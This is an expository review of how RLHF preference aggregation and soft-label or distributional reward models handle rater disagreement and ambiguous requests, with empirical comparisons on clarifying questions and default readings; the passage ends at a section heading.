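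Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others reject, but whether it does so depends on the other responses in the comparison. Suppose the company adds response D, which says only that seasons differ from sport to sport and is worth 1 to everyone. The 60 now rank the responses A, C, D, B, and the 40 rank them B, C, D, A. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, C gets 200 points, A 180, B 120 and D 100. C wins because everyone ranks it above D, while only 60 people rank A above D.

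Taking majority votes first would reverse this result. A beats each of the other three by 60 to 40, so it wins every comparison if the company stores only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this preprocessing replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. C's unanimous win over D then counts the same as any of A's 60-40 wins. In this example, the reward model favours the answer that covers both sports if the company keeps all the votes, but American football if it keeps only one label per pair.

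Keeping all the votes can also lead to the wrong choice. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value response X at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value response Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values response Z at 2. X has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60-40, but Y has the highest Borda count because it beats Z 90-10.

Changing the voting rule can only partly reduce such losses. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and others for raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a higher setting η means that people more reliably choose the response they value more. When η is large, the best response is worth about η times as much as the Borda winner in the worst case. For any rule that uses one comparison per rater, this worst-case ratio is at least about η/2.

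### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to an idealised reward model with unlimited votes on every pair of responses, and assumes every pair is equally likely to come up. Halpern and colleagues give a version in which responses that appear more often count for more. Near-copies can therefore change the scores. If the company added nine rewordings of B to the original three responses, C's average vote share against its rivals would rise from 50% to about 58%, close to A's 60%, although the raters' opinions hadn't changed.

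The theorem also assumes that each response can have any score, independently of the others. A real reward model calculates all its scores with the same network, so learning from one comparison can change its scores for other responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. Many datasets, including HelpSteer2, also have only two responses per request. The Borda count then just identifies the response with more votes, and the model's score for an answer like C depends on what it has learned from other requests.

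Some kinds of hidden context do no harm under these assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to each one. That condition reasonably describes careless errors but not the football question, where the value of A depends heavily on the sport, the value of C doesn't depend on it at all, and whatever makes A better for a rater makes B worse. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) adds that without a penalty to keep the assistant near its starting model, training always selects the response with the highest Borda count, so the assistant's behaviour can't reflect a lack of consensus.

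### Can a reward model recognise a divided pair?

A reward model that has learned from every vote should give similar scores to two responses that divide people evenly, and very different scores when everyone prefers the same one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, using either combined labels or all the individual ones, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also tested two larger published reward models on MultiPref.

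Zhang and colleagues treated a small difference between two responses' scores as a prediction that raters would be strongly divided, meaning that each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

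| Reward model | Labels used in training | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Combined | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry | Every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Predicts ratings directly | Combined | not tested | 0.488 |
| Predicts ratings directly | Every rating | not tested | 0.481 |
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | Existing datasets, including part of HelpSteer2 | 0.494 | not tested |
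| Nemotron (70 billion parameters) | Combined, from part of HelpSteer2 | 0.400 | not tested |

None of the models did better than chance. If strongly divided pairs were as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, there were about 55 for MultiPref and 75 for HelpSteer2. With so few pairs, sampling error could move the models' results by about 0.08 in either direction, so most are indistinguishable from 0.5. Nemotron's 0.400 may reflect a real tendency to score the two responses in a divided pair further apart.

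Training on every vote made the Bradley-Terry models less confident. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, the average probability the models gave the response they favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But it also fell on pairs that most raters had called a tie, from 0.66 to 0.58. The models became less confident in general without learning which pairs people disagree about.

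The results for the model that predicts ratings directly are similar. With combined labels, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on HelpSteer2 pairs with clear agreement, 1.22 on all pairs with diverging preferences, and 1.34 on the strongly divided ones. Agreed ties had the smallest average difference, 0.86. A small difference was therefore a better sign that raters found the responses about equally good than that they strongly disagreed.

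These results are consistent with the calculation that a 60-40 vote produces a difference of 0.405, because that calculation applies to a pair whose votes the model was trained on, while the test required the model to predict votes on new pairs. Two responses that follow different readings may also differ in length or detail, and a model that has learned to reward those features can give the two responses very different scores. A single score can't separately record that people are likely to disagree, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, developed reward models that output a distribution of scores.

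## How raters' readings can become a model's defaults

When 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer about American football, training can produce an assistant that gives that answer 98% of the time, according to a formula. For this to happen in a real assistant, raters must settle on one reading of a request, prefer a complete answer that fits it, and seldom reward a response that asks what the user meant. The trained model must then act on the majority's reading for every user, including those who meant something else.

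The evidence for these steps is uneven. People often settle on one reading without noticing another, and raters of sentence pairs stayed confident even on items that divided them. Raters also have an obvious reason to prefer the answer that fits their reading, since the other looks like a mistake. A rater who notices both meanings may still have to pick a response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends giving raters an "unsure" option and tracking how often they choose it, because frequent use may point to ambiguous items. Much less is known about how human raters treat clarifying questions.

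### Judging only the next turn

Raters normally see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the assistant's next turn. They can judge an answer immediately, but the value of a clarifying question depends on what follows it, which they don't see. Zhang, Knox and Choi conjecture that raters therefore favour "complete but presumptuous answers", and that assistants trained on their choices learn to guess what the user meant.

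Suppose the football raters also see response Q, which asks whether the user means American football or soccer. The 60 who have American football in mind prefer A to Q because A gives them a date. The 40 who have soccer in mind may prefer Q to A because A is about the wrong sport. If they do, A beats Q by 60 to 40, and by the same reasoning Q beats B by 60 to 40. Response C, which covered both sports, got the same votes against A and B, so training would favour A over Q as strongly as it favoured A over C. If some of the 40 see no value in a question and vote for A, Q loses to A by more.

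Showing raters the rest of the conversation would not be enough to change this. The 60 would still prefer A, because it gives them the same date one turn sooner. Q wins under the method Zhang, Knox and Choi propose because they also combine the judgements differently, scoring each response by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. That share is 100% for Q (if the follow-up answers are right) and 60% for A. Judging a single turn is probably only part of the problem, because a rater who has one reading in mind also has no personal use for the question.

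Zhang, Knox and Choi say they "speculate" about why GPT-4 and Gemini answered the football question as though it had one meaning. Their experiments use simulated users in place of raters to train models to ask useful questions. This tests a remedy but doesn't show what caused the models' answers.

### How often assistants ask

If the conjecture is right, assistants should seldom ask what an ambiguous request means, even when they can classify it as ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026) tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing* with ten models and 1,000 questions from AmbigNQ (which they call AmbigQA), 575 of them labelled ambiguous. In one test, the models answered the questions, and another model, GPT-5-nano, checked each response for a clarifying question. In a separate test, the researchers explained in the prompt what ambiguity is and asked the models whether each question was ambiguous.

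The table gives results for six of the models. (The paper's text calls the two Claude models version 3.5, but one of its tables lists version 4.5.)

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
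| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. When the researchers supplied Wikipedia passages with the questions, the highest rate fell to 2.4%. Claude Haiku asked most often, but it asked just as often about clear questions, so ambiguity doesn't seem to have prompted its requests.

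The evidence that the models recognised ambiguity is weaker than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones, and Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two groups. GPT-4.1 labelled about half of the rewritten questions ambiguous, which annotators had written to have a single meaning. Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct, since the dataset's labels are open to dispute. Still, a model that labels half of all clear questions ambiguous would annoy users if it asked for clarification each time.

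A low rate of asking also doesn't mean that the models assumed one reading, because a response that gave dates for both sports would count as an answer. The task called for answers, which may have discouraged questions. Su and Cardie attribute the behaviour to training that rewards whatever raters find helpful, but they did not compare models trained in different ways.

Newer models ask for clarification more often in some settings. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three research agents, which search for sources over many steps and write a long report. The researchers removed the scope (such as the time or place), the technical terms and the user's stated preferences from detailed research questions, separately and together. With all of these removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark. The other two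 agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 2% or fewer.

In most of the remaining runs, the agent gave no sign of having detected a gap. GPT-5.4 gave no sign in 55 to 74% of runs, and in the rest it stated an assumption and went ahead. When only the scope was missing, it asked in fewer than 2% of runs. This matters because people seem to leave out scope most often. Wen and colleagues collected 176 cases in which three junior researchers had added information to a question after an unsatisfactory answer, and 45% of the first attempts lacked scope. In Su and Cardie's test, models that correctly labelled a question ambiguous cited missing scope less often than people did.

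On one benchmark, ResearchQA, the agents' scores fell by 60 to 65% when all the details were missing, because the reports no longer covered what the original question required. The share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly, so a user could check every source and still not notice that the report answered a different question.

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make wrong assumptions about what a question means. They gave a simulated user one reading of a question, and the user corrected the model whenever an answer didn't fit that reading. On AmbigNQ questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88. Only 32% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 31% of Claude Opus 4.6's had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

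Those percentages are close to what a fixed default would produce. The test used 1,142 questions with 3,649 readings, and each reading got its own conversation. A model that never asked for clarification and always assumed the same reading of a question would match the simulated user's reading in 1,142 of 3,649 conversations, or 31%. Real users would probably see fewer errors, because the test gives rare readings as much weight as common ones. If 95% of the people who ask a question mean the same thing, a model that assumes that meaning will usually be right.

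### Which readings become defaults

Dutta and colleagues examined the conversations and described a "default entity trap", in which a model chooses the internationally dominant meaning, such as the American version of something over the British one or a film over a radio programme. They don't report how often this happened. An audit of legal and administrative questions gives figures for one kind of default, the country whose rules a model assumes.

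For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Legal protections for freedom of religion or belief". They gave the prompts, in English and Chinese, to seven models, four from American companies and three from Chinese ones. They tested each model under three system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's message). A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 responses used. A second person labelled 150 of the responses, and the two agreed well (kappa = 0.78).

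| System prompt | English prompts: US rules | English prompts: several countries or none | Chinese prompts: China's rules | Chinese prompts: several countries or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 72% | 51% | 48% |
| Answer directly and concisely | 25% | 73% | 45% | 53% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 9% | 53.3% | 43% |

The figures are averages over the seven models. The 74.5% shows which country the models default to when told to give a single answer, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users receive American rules. Without that instruction, about a quarter of the English responses assumed the United States, and most either compared countries or described general principles. The default was stronger in Chinese, where about half the responses used China's rules even without the instruction. A Chinese speaker living in Canada could easily receive rules that don't apply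 there.

Every model was more likely to use US rules in English and China's rules in Chinese, wherever its developer was based. When told to give one answer, the Chinese companies' models used US rules for 81% of the English prompts, compared with 70% for the American companies' models. American raters alone don't easily explain this. Raters could still be the cause if the Chinese companies used preference data from American raters, or if raters working in each language tended to assume the country they associate with it.

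Malaviya and colleagues looked for defaults in a wider range of requests. They had GPT-4o answer up to 1,000 requests for each of several user characteristics without telling it anything about the user. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people. It rated the answers as more relevant to people in Western cultures than to others, to people with middle or high incomes than to those with low incomes, and to young and middle-aged adults than to children or older people. It also rated them as more relevant to people with a basic understanding of the subject than to experts.

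Malaviya and colleagues call this a potential bias, because people's ratings of 75 answers only partly matched Gemini's. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. Gemini may also have its own defaults about what an older person, for example, would find relevant. An answer can also suit one group better without reflecting a different reading of the request. A recipe with expensive ingredients suits richer users, but everyone who asked for it may have meant the same thing.

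An assistant can fall back on a default even when it has the information it needs to avoid it. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests, such as one for reliable mobile carriers, where the right answer depends on a fact the user revealed in an earlier conversation about something else. Even recent models, including GPT-5.4, gave responses that fitted the user only about half the time.

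### What changes during preference training

To find out whether training causes these defaults, researchers need to compare a model before and after training. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They studied how people make sure they understand each other in conversation, such as by asking for clarification, asking follow-up questions and acknowledging what the other person said. In 100 emotional support conversations, they replaced each of the supporter's turns with one written by a model and checked whether the model did these things where the human had.

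Researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small model, first on demonstrations and then on preference pairs with DPO, and tested ten versions saved during each stage. The model's agreement with the human supporters about when to ask for clarification showed no trend during training on demonstrations, but fell during preference training (the correlation between training steps and kappa, a measure of agreement, was -0.78). Agreement on the other two behaviours also fell.

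In the paper, the model asked clarifying questions slightly more often after preference training. They appeared in 0.47% of its turns after the demonstrations and 0.93% after DPO, compared with 3.05% for the human supporters. The timing of the model's questions matched the humans' less well after DPO, but this result is uncertain for clarification because the questions were so rare that the estimates of kappa before and after DPO overlap widely. The ten saved versions also came from one training run, so they aren't ten independent results.

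Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraFeedback, the dataset used for DPO, and found a question in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones. The next-turn conjecture predicts this preference for responses without questions. However, the search counted every question, including offers of further help, and UltraFeedback's preferences were generated by AI, so the result can't show how human raters treat clarifying questions.

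A further comparison used models that another team had trained on human preferences. Reinforcement learning reduced the three behaviours by an average of 7% and DPO reduced them by 12%, while both lowered agreement with the human supporters by around 40%. This is the most direct evidence that training on human judgements can make a model take understanding for granted. However, it comes from support conversations, where people may ask questions to show interest, and nobody recorded what the raters thought the users meant.

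Preference training can also push the other way, depending on which responses the training data favour. In *It Depends* (2025), DPO training on examples that included clearly ambiguous questions shifted a model's responses towards clarifying questions and hedged answers in every language tested.

### How AI judges treat clarifying questions

Many developers now use language models to judge responses, both to label training data and to compare assistants. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested how an AI judge scores responses to underspecified requests from an existing dataset. Responses that gave several possible answers averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

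WildBench, which also uses AI judges, showed the same preference for answering over asking. Zhang and colleagues found eight underspecified requests among its most divisive. For six of them, one of the models asked a question, and that model lost in five of the six. The sample is tiny, and the difference in average scores could partly reflect length or detail. But if a developer uses such scores to choose between versions of an assistant, a version that asks questions is at a disadvantage, whatever human raters prefer.

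AI judges may also favor different responses than human raters who each have one reading in mind. The 60 football raters prefer A, which covers only their sport, to C, which covers both. The AI judge favored responses such as C, although Zhang and colleagues did not report how it scored responses that covered only one reading. An assistant trained on such scores might well list several readings, much as most of the English responses in the audit either compared countries or avoided choosing one. Training on ratings from people who each had their own country in mind would be less likely to produce that pattern.

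### Other sources of a default

The text a model learns from before any rater is involved could supply the default on its own. Wang and Suresh say that English phrases such as "income tax" probably appear most often near American institutions, and Chinese legal terms near Chinese ones. They also say that only about 8% of the text used to train Llama 3 was in languages other than English. This would explain why the assumed country changes with the language of the prompt, and why models from both countries behave alike. They did not measure how often the phrases appear near these institutions, and they say their audit can't separate this cause from human feedback.

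Preference training can leave such a default unchanged. If the starting model answers the football question about the NFL 90% of the time and raters split evenly between A and B, the assistant stays at 90% after training. An observer who saw only the finished assistant might blame the raters, although they had no preference as a group. A 60 to 40 split in favour of A would have strengthened the existing default.

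Systems that search may also get defaults from the documents they retrieve. Wen and colleagues asked DR Tulu about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the surgery, the report shifted towards patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. That shift may reflect what the medical literature covers most, so a rater's assumption isn't needed to explain it.

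Developers also write rules for how a model should behave. Zhang and colleagues say that systems such as Claude and GPT have instructions not to respond to just one interpretation of an underspecified request, but they don't quote the instructions. Such rules would work against the default, and could be another reason so many responses in the audit covered several countries. Developers can also use a rule to choose the reading, as OpenAI did in its instruction to InstructGPT's evaluators about the word "football".

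Training alone does not determine whether a model commits to a reading, because system prompts also have a large effect. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity, wrong assumptions on AmbigNQ fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the average conversation more than doubled in length, and repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also found that prompting could make conversations more efficient or help models work out what the user meant, depending on the method.

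Prompts seem to have less influence over which reading a model chooses. In the audit, the link between language and country held under all three system prompts. Hidden instructions that companies can add to their online models, including ones about the user's likely location, are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wang and Suresh ran three of the models (one Llama and two Qwen) on their own machines, where no company could add instructions to each request, and found the same pattern.

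When a language model labels a preference pair, the label depends on how that model interprets the request. If human preferences shaped the model, an assumption raters made years earlier could pass through its labels to a new assistant that no human rater has scored. The model's default interpretation could also have come from ordinary text, in which case raters might have had no part in it.

None of these studies traces a model's default to readings that raters recorded. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) comes closest in method, estimating how long raters look at each word while they compare two responses. Gaze data can show that a rater read "football" twice, but not which sport the rater had in mind.

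A direct test would use two groups of raters who interpret the same requests differently and report their interpretations, for example Americans and Britons judging answers about football. Researchers would train two copies of one model, each on one group's judgements of the same responses, and compare both with the original model. If each copy moved towards its own group's interpretation, raters would be a cause of the default. If both kept the original model's interpretation, the default would have to come from somewhere else.

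## Training on the whole distribution of judgements

A company that has several judgements of each item can train a model to predict how the raters divided, instead of reducing their judgements to one label. Researchers call this soft-label training because the target is a set of shares, such as 60% and 40%, whereas a hard label gives one answer all the weight. Most experiments with soft labels use models that classify texts or images, but some use reward models, and a few use language models that write answers.

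### The loss on a divided item

Soft-label training minimises the cross-entropy between the raters' shares and the model's predictions:

H(p, q) = -(p_1 log q_1 + ... + p_C log q_C)

Here p_c is the share of raters who chose label c, q_c is the model's probability for that label, and C is the number of labels. In the football case, 60% of raters chose response A and 40% chose response B. The table compares the loss, calculated with natural logarithms, for this 60-40 target and for the majority label.

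| Model's probability for A | Loss with the 60-40 target | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 90% | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 1.848 | 0.010 |

With the majority label as the target, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in that label. With the 60-40 target, the loss is lowest when the model gives A 60%, and it rises steeply as the model approaches certainty. The minimum is 0.673, the entropy of the votes, so the loss never reaches zero. Any loss above that is the KL divergence between the raters' shares and the model's, which is 0.311 when the model gives A 90%.

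### Drawing one vote at a time

Training programs usually go through a dataset many times. On each pass, a program can pick one rater's label at random and treat it as the right answer, instead of using the shares directly. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that this method has the same expected loss as soft-label training. If the model gives A 60%, its loss is 0.511 on passes that draw a vote for A and 0.916 on passes that draw a vote for B. The average is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673, as in the table.

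However, individual training steps are noisier. The extra variance in the push on A's probability is p(1 - p), which is 0.24 for a 60-40 item and zero for a unanimous one, so the noise is concentrated on items that raters disagree about.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested both methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. With all the votes, cross-entropy on new images was 0.505 for random draws and 0.510 for soft labels, compared with 0.728 for majority labels. With only five votes per image, random draws did better than soft labels, at 0.560 against 0.586. But each result averages five training runs, and soft labels did worse with 50 votes (0.563) than with 25 (0.539), so chance variation is probably not much smaller than the five-vote advantage of random draws.

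The program has to keep drawing new labels. The loss was 0.503 when it drew a new label on every pass, and 0.669 when it kept each label for 50 passes. A network that sees the same label repeatedly can memorise it without learning how people's judgements are divided. Datasets with one rater per item, like most of InstructGPT's comparisons, have this weakness if a model trains on them for many passes.

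### Comparisons on text and on images

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on two language tasks and one image task. The language tasks were natural language inference, with data from ChaosNLI, and rating the politeness of texts, with data from POPQUORN. The image task used CIFAR-10H, with extra weight on images that people labelled differently. Singh and colleagues left a large pretrained network unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it, whereas Kohli trained an entire language model, DeBERTa, on ChaosNLI.

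| Study and dataset | Items | Labels per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, ChaosNLI (text) | 3,113 | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Singh and colleagues, POPQUORN (text) | 3,700 | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Singh and colleagues, CIFAR-10H (images) | 1,103 | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
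| Kohli, ChaosNLI (text) | 3,113 | 100 | 76.9% | 77.8% | 0.226 | 0.136 |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's top choice matched the majority's. It improved significantly only in Singh and colleagues' ChaosNLI experiment and stayed about the same elsewhere. Learning the whole distribution therefore didn't make the models worse at predicting the most common label.

Soft labels reduced the divergence from the raters' shares in every case. Singh and colleagues found reductions of 32% for the images, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for POPQUORN. These average 20%, although they report the average as 32%. Kohli's model improved by 40% on ChaosNLI, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the model and on how much of it researchers train.

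Label smoothing requires no extra votes, but in Kohli's tests it gave only part of the benefit of soft labels. It takes some of the weight from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels, which makes a model less confident. Kohli tried five strengths of smoothing, and the best divergence was 0.175, better than with plain majority labels but worse than with soft labels. Smoothing also didn't help the model learn which items divide people. The correlation between the entropy of its predictions and the entropy of the raters' labels was between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, about the same as without it, compared with 0.64 with soft labels.

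Smoothing treats every item alike. On the third of items that divided people most, strong smoothing had slightly lower divergence than soft labels (0.143 against 0.167), but on the clearest third its divergence was more than twice as high (0.265 against 0.121). An assistant trained this way would hedge on every request, including those that nobody finds unclear.

Collecting more votes can also help by correcting bad labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this benefit from the benefit of using soft labels. They had 480 people judge images of handwritten digits and of ambiguous digits generated by a model. For about a third of the generated images, the new majority label differed from the original top label.

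For generated digits on which people disagreed, correcting the labels to the new majority choice raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the network. Switching from those labels to the share of votes for each label added 4.4 to 6.3 points. For digits on which people agreed, correcting the labels gave the larger gain, 9 to 15 points. The comparisons by Singh and colleagues and by Kohli don't confuse the effect of correcting labels with the effect of using soft ones, because their majority and soft labels came from the same votes.

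Pavlovic and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to language. A blurred digit can be hard to recognise, but people can read the word "football" clearly and still take it to mean different sports. ChaosNLI is closer to the problem of unclear requests, although its raters choose among three fixed labels for a pair of sentences.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Keeping every rater's vote on a preference pair in the Bradley-Terry loss is a form of soft-label training. Reward models trained this way still failed to identify pairs that strongly divided raters, because a single score per response can't represent both how good the response is and how much people disagree about it.

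Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023 to detect hidden context, including differences in how raters interpret their instructions. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean and a variance, which define a bell curve, and another outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores. In the bell-curve version, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

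P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A - m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a response's score, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic data in which raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the model was trained on the helpfulness judgements alone, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in its scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the two sets combined. The model's scores reflected the effect of a missing variable, the quality being judged, even though the training data didn't label which pairs had been judged for which quality.

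Votes that record only the winner give such a model little information about the spread. If 60% of raters choose A, the formula fixes only the ratio of the difference in means to the combined spread, at about 0.25. A difference of 0.25 with a spread of 1 fits the votes as well as a difference of 1 with a spread of 4, even though raters would hardly care which response they got in the first case and would care a great deal in the second. Comparisons with other responses can help, but many datasets have only two responses per request.

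Zhang and colleagues, who analysed the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, addressed this by also using how strongly each rater preferred a response. Their model predicts a bell curve for the difference between the two responses' scores, r_A - r_B, and a rater's judgement depends on where the difference falls. A difference between -0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and 1.5 or more is a significant preference for A. The matching negative intervals are preferences for B. The area under the curve in each interval is the predicted share of raters who give that judgement, and training brings these shares closer to the actual shares among all the votes.

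The table shows what this adds. Both rows describe a pair on which A wins 60% of the time if raters have to choose.

| Difference in scores | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.25, standard deviation 1 | 11% | 30% | 37% | 19% | 4% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 4 | 45% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 27% |

These rows can be told apart only if the data includes the strength of each preference as well as the winner. Zhang and colleagues also account for raters tending to judge similar responses similarly. The more raters call a pair a tie, the more closely the model links the two responses' scores during training, which narrows the spread of the difference between them.

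After training, they look for divided pairs by calculating |m_A - m_B| - λ(s_A + s_B), where m is a response's average score, s is the spread of its scores, and λ is a constant tuned on separate data. A low value means that the averages are close and the spreads are wide. For HelpSteer2, they also built a model that predicts what share of raters will give a response each of the five helpfulness scores. It flags a response as divisive if the lowest and highest scores are both likely.

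In the results below, accuracy is how often the model correctly predicts an individual rater's preference. Detection is the AUROC for finding pairs that strongly divided raters, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
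| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all votes with strengths | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Share of raters giving each score | not tested | not tested | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The model that uses strengths predicts preferences as well as the standard model and is better at finding pairs that divide raters. None of these models can come near an accuracy of 1, because even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice is wrong for the raters who dissent.

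### How useful is the detection?

Detection at 0.615 is better than chance but weak. About 11% of MultiPref pairs strongly divide raters, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 110 such pairs. If the detection scores of divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, the 100 pairs ranked most likely to be divided would include about 20 that are, compared with 11 in a random 100. The company would miss the other 90 or so. On HelpSteer2, where 15% of pairs are strongly divided, the better model's top 100 would include about 30 divided pairs.

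That could help a company decide where to spend money on extra raters, but it can't show that a particular request divides people. The estimates are also rough, because the MultiPref test probably had only about 55 strongly divided pairs. Most of the WildBench requests that the best HelpSteer2 model marked as divisive were not underspecified.

A single bell curve is also the wrong shape for ratings of a request with two readings. In the football case, 60 raters would call A much better, 40 would call B much better, and nobody would be in between, but the wider curve in the table puts 29% of raters in the middle three columns. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* found the same problem when it fitted single curves to ratings with two peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model that can produce several peaks. It reports that raters' scores often form clusters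 or opposite camps, and that the model produces several peaks more often when people disagree strongly.

A reward model can predict a distribution and still lose this kind of disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out preferences that contradict each other before training. This leaves disagreement about degree, for example when two raters both prefer A but one rates B "normal" and the other rates it "bad". The method would probably filter out the 40 votes for the soccer answer as contradictions.

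A developer who has a distribution of scores for a response can judge the response by the low end of that range, as Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest. This penalises responses that some raters strongly dislike. In their experiment, one reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one 32% of the time. Judging by the lowest 1% of the range cut this to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

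In the football case, this rule would favour response C, which gives both dates and is worth 8 to everyone, over A, which is worth 10 to some people and 0 to others. But it would also favour a muddled version of C worth 1 to everyone, because A's worst case is 0. Comparing average values would favour the good version of C over A but not the muddled one, provided the model had learned those values correctly.

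### How many raters an item needs

Keeping disagreement costs more because a company has to pay several people to judge the same item. Kohli measured how much of the benefit of 100 raters remains with fewer. The table shows the remaining share of the improvement over majority labels on ChaosNLI.

| Raters per item | Improvement in matching the raters' shares | Improvement in learning which items divide people |
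|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few raters are enough to estimate the size of a clear majority, but not to show whether a minority exists. If 60% of people think of American football, three raters will all think of the same sport 28% of the time, so the item will look unanimous. With ten raters, this happens less than 1% of the time. HelpSteer2 has three to five raters per response and MultiPref has four per pair, which may help explain why reward models trained on them are poor at identifying pairs that divide raters.

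Kohli got more from small panels without adding raters, by adding a fraction of an imaginary vote to every label. With three possible labels and a third of a vote added to each, three unanimous votes become shares of 83%, 8% and 8%. Ten raters with this adjustment matched the crowd's shares almost as well as 100 raters without it, but the adjustment didn't significantly improve the model's ability to identify which items divide people.

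Pavlovic and colleagues got useful soft labels from about six raters per image. However, their raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, so one person could report several possibilities and give more information than a single vote would.

None of these experiments shows how to divide a fixed budget between more requests and more judgements per request. For the price of ten judgements on each of 3,000 requests, a company could buy one judgement on each of 30,000. Kohli kept the number of items the same and used all 100 labels to decide when to stop training, so a real project with ten raters might do somewhat worse. Public data are also limited. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public preference datasets with several judgements per comparison, each containing about 8,000 to 40,000 pairs.

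### Can language models predict the votes?

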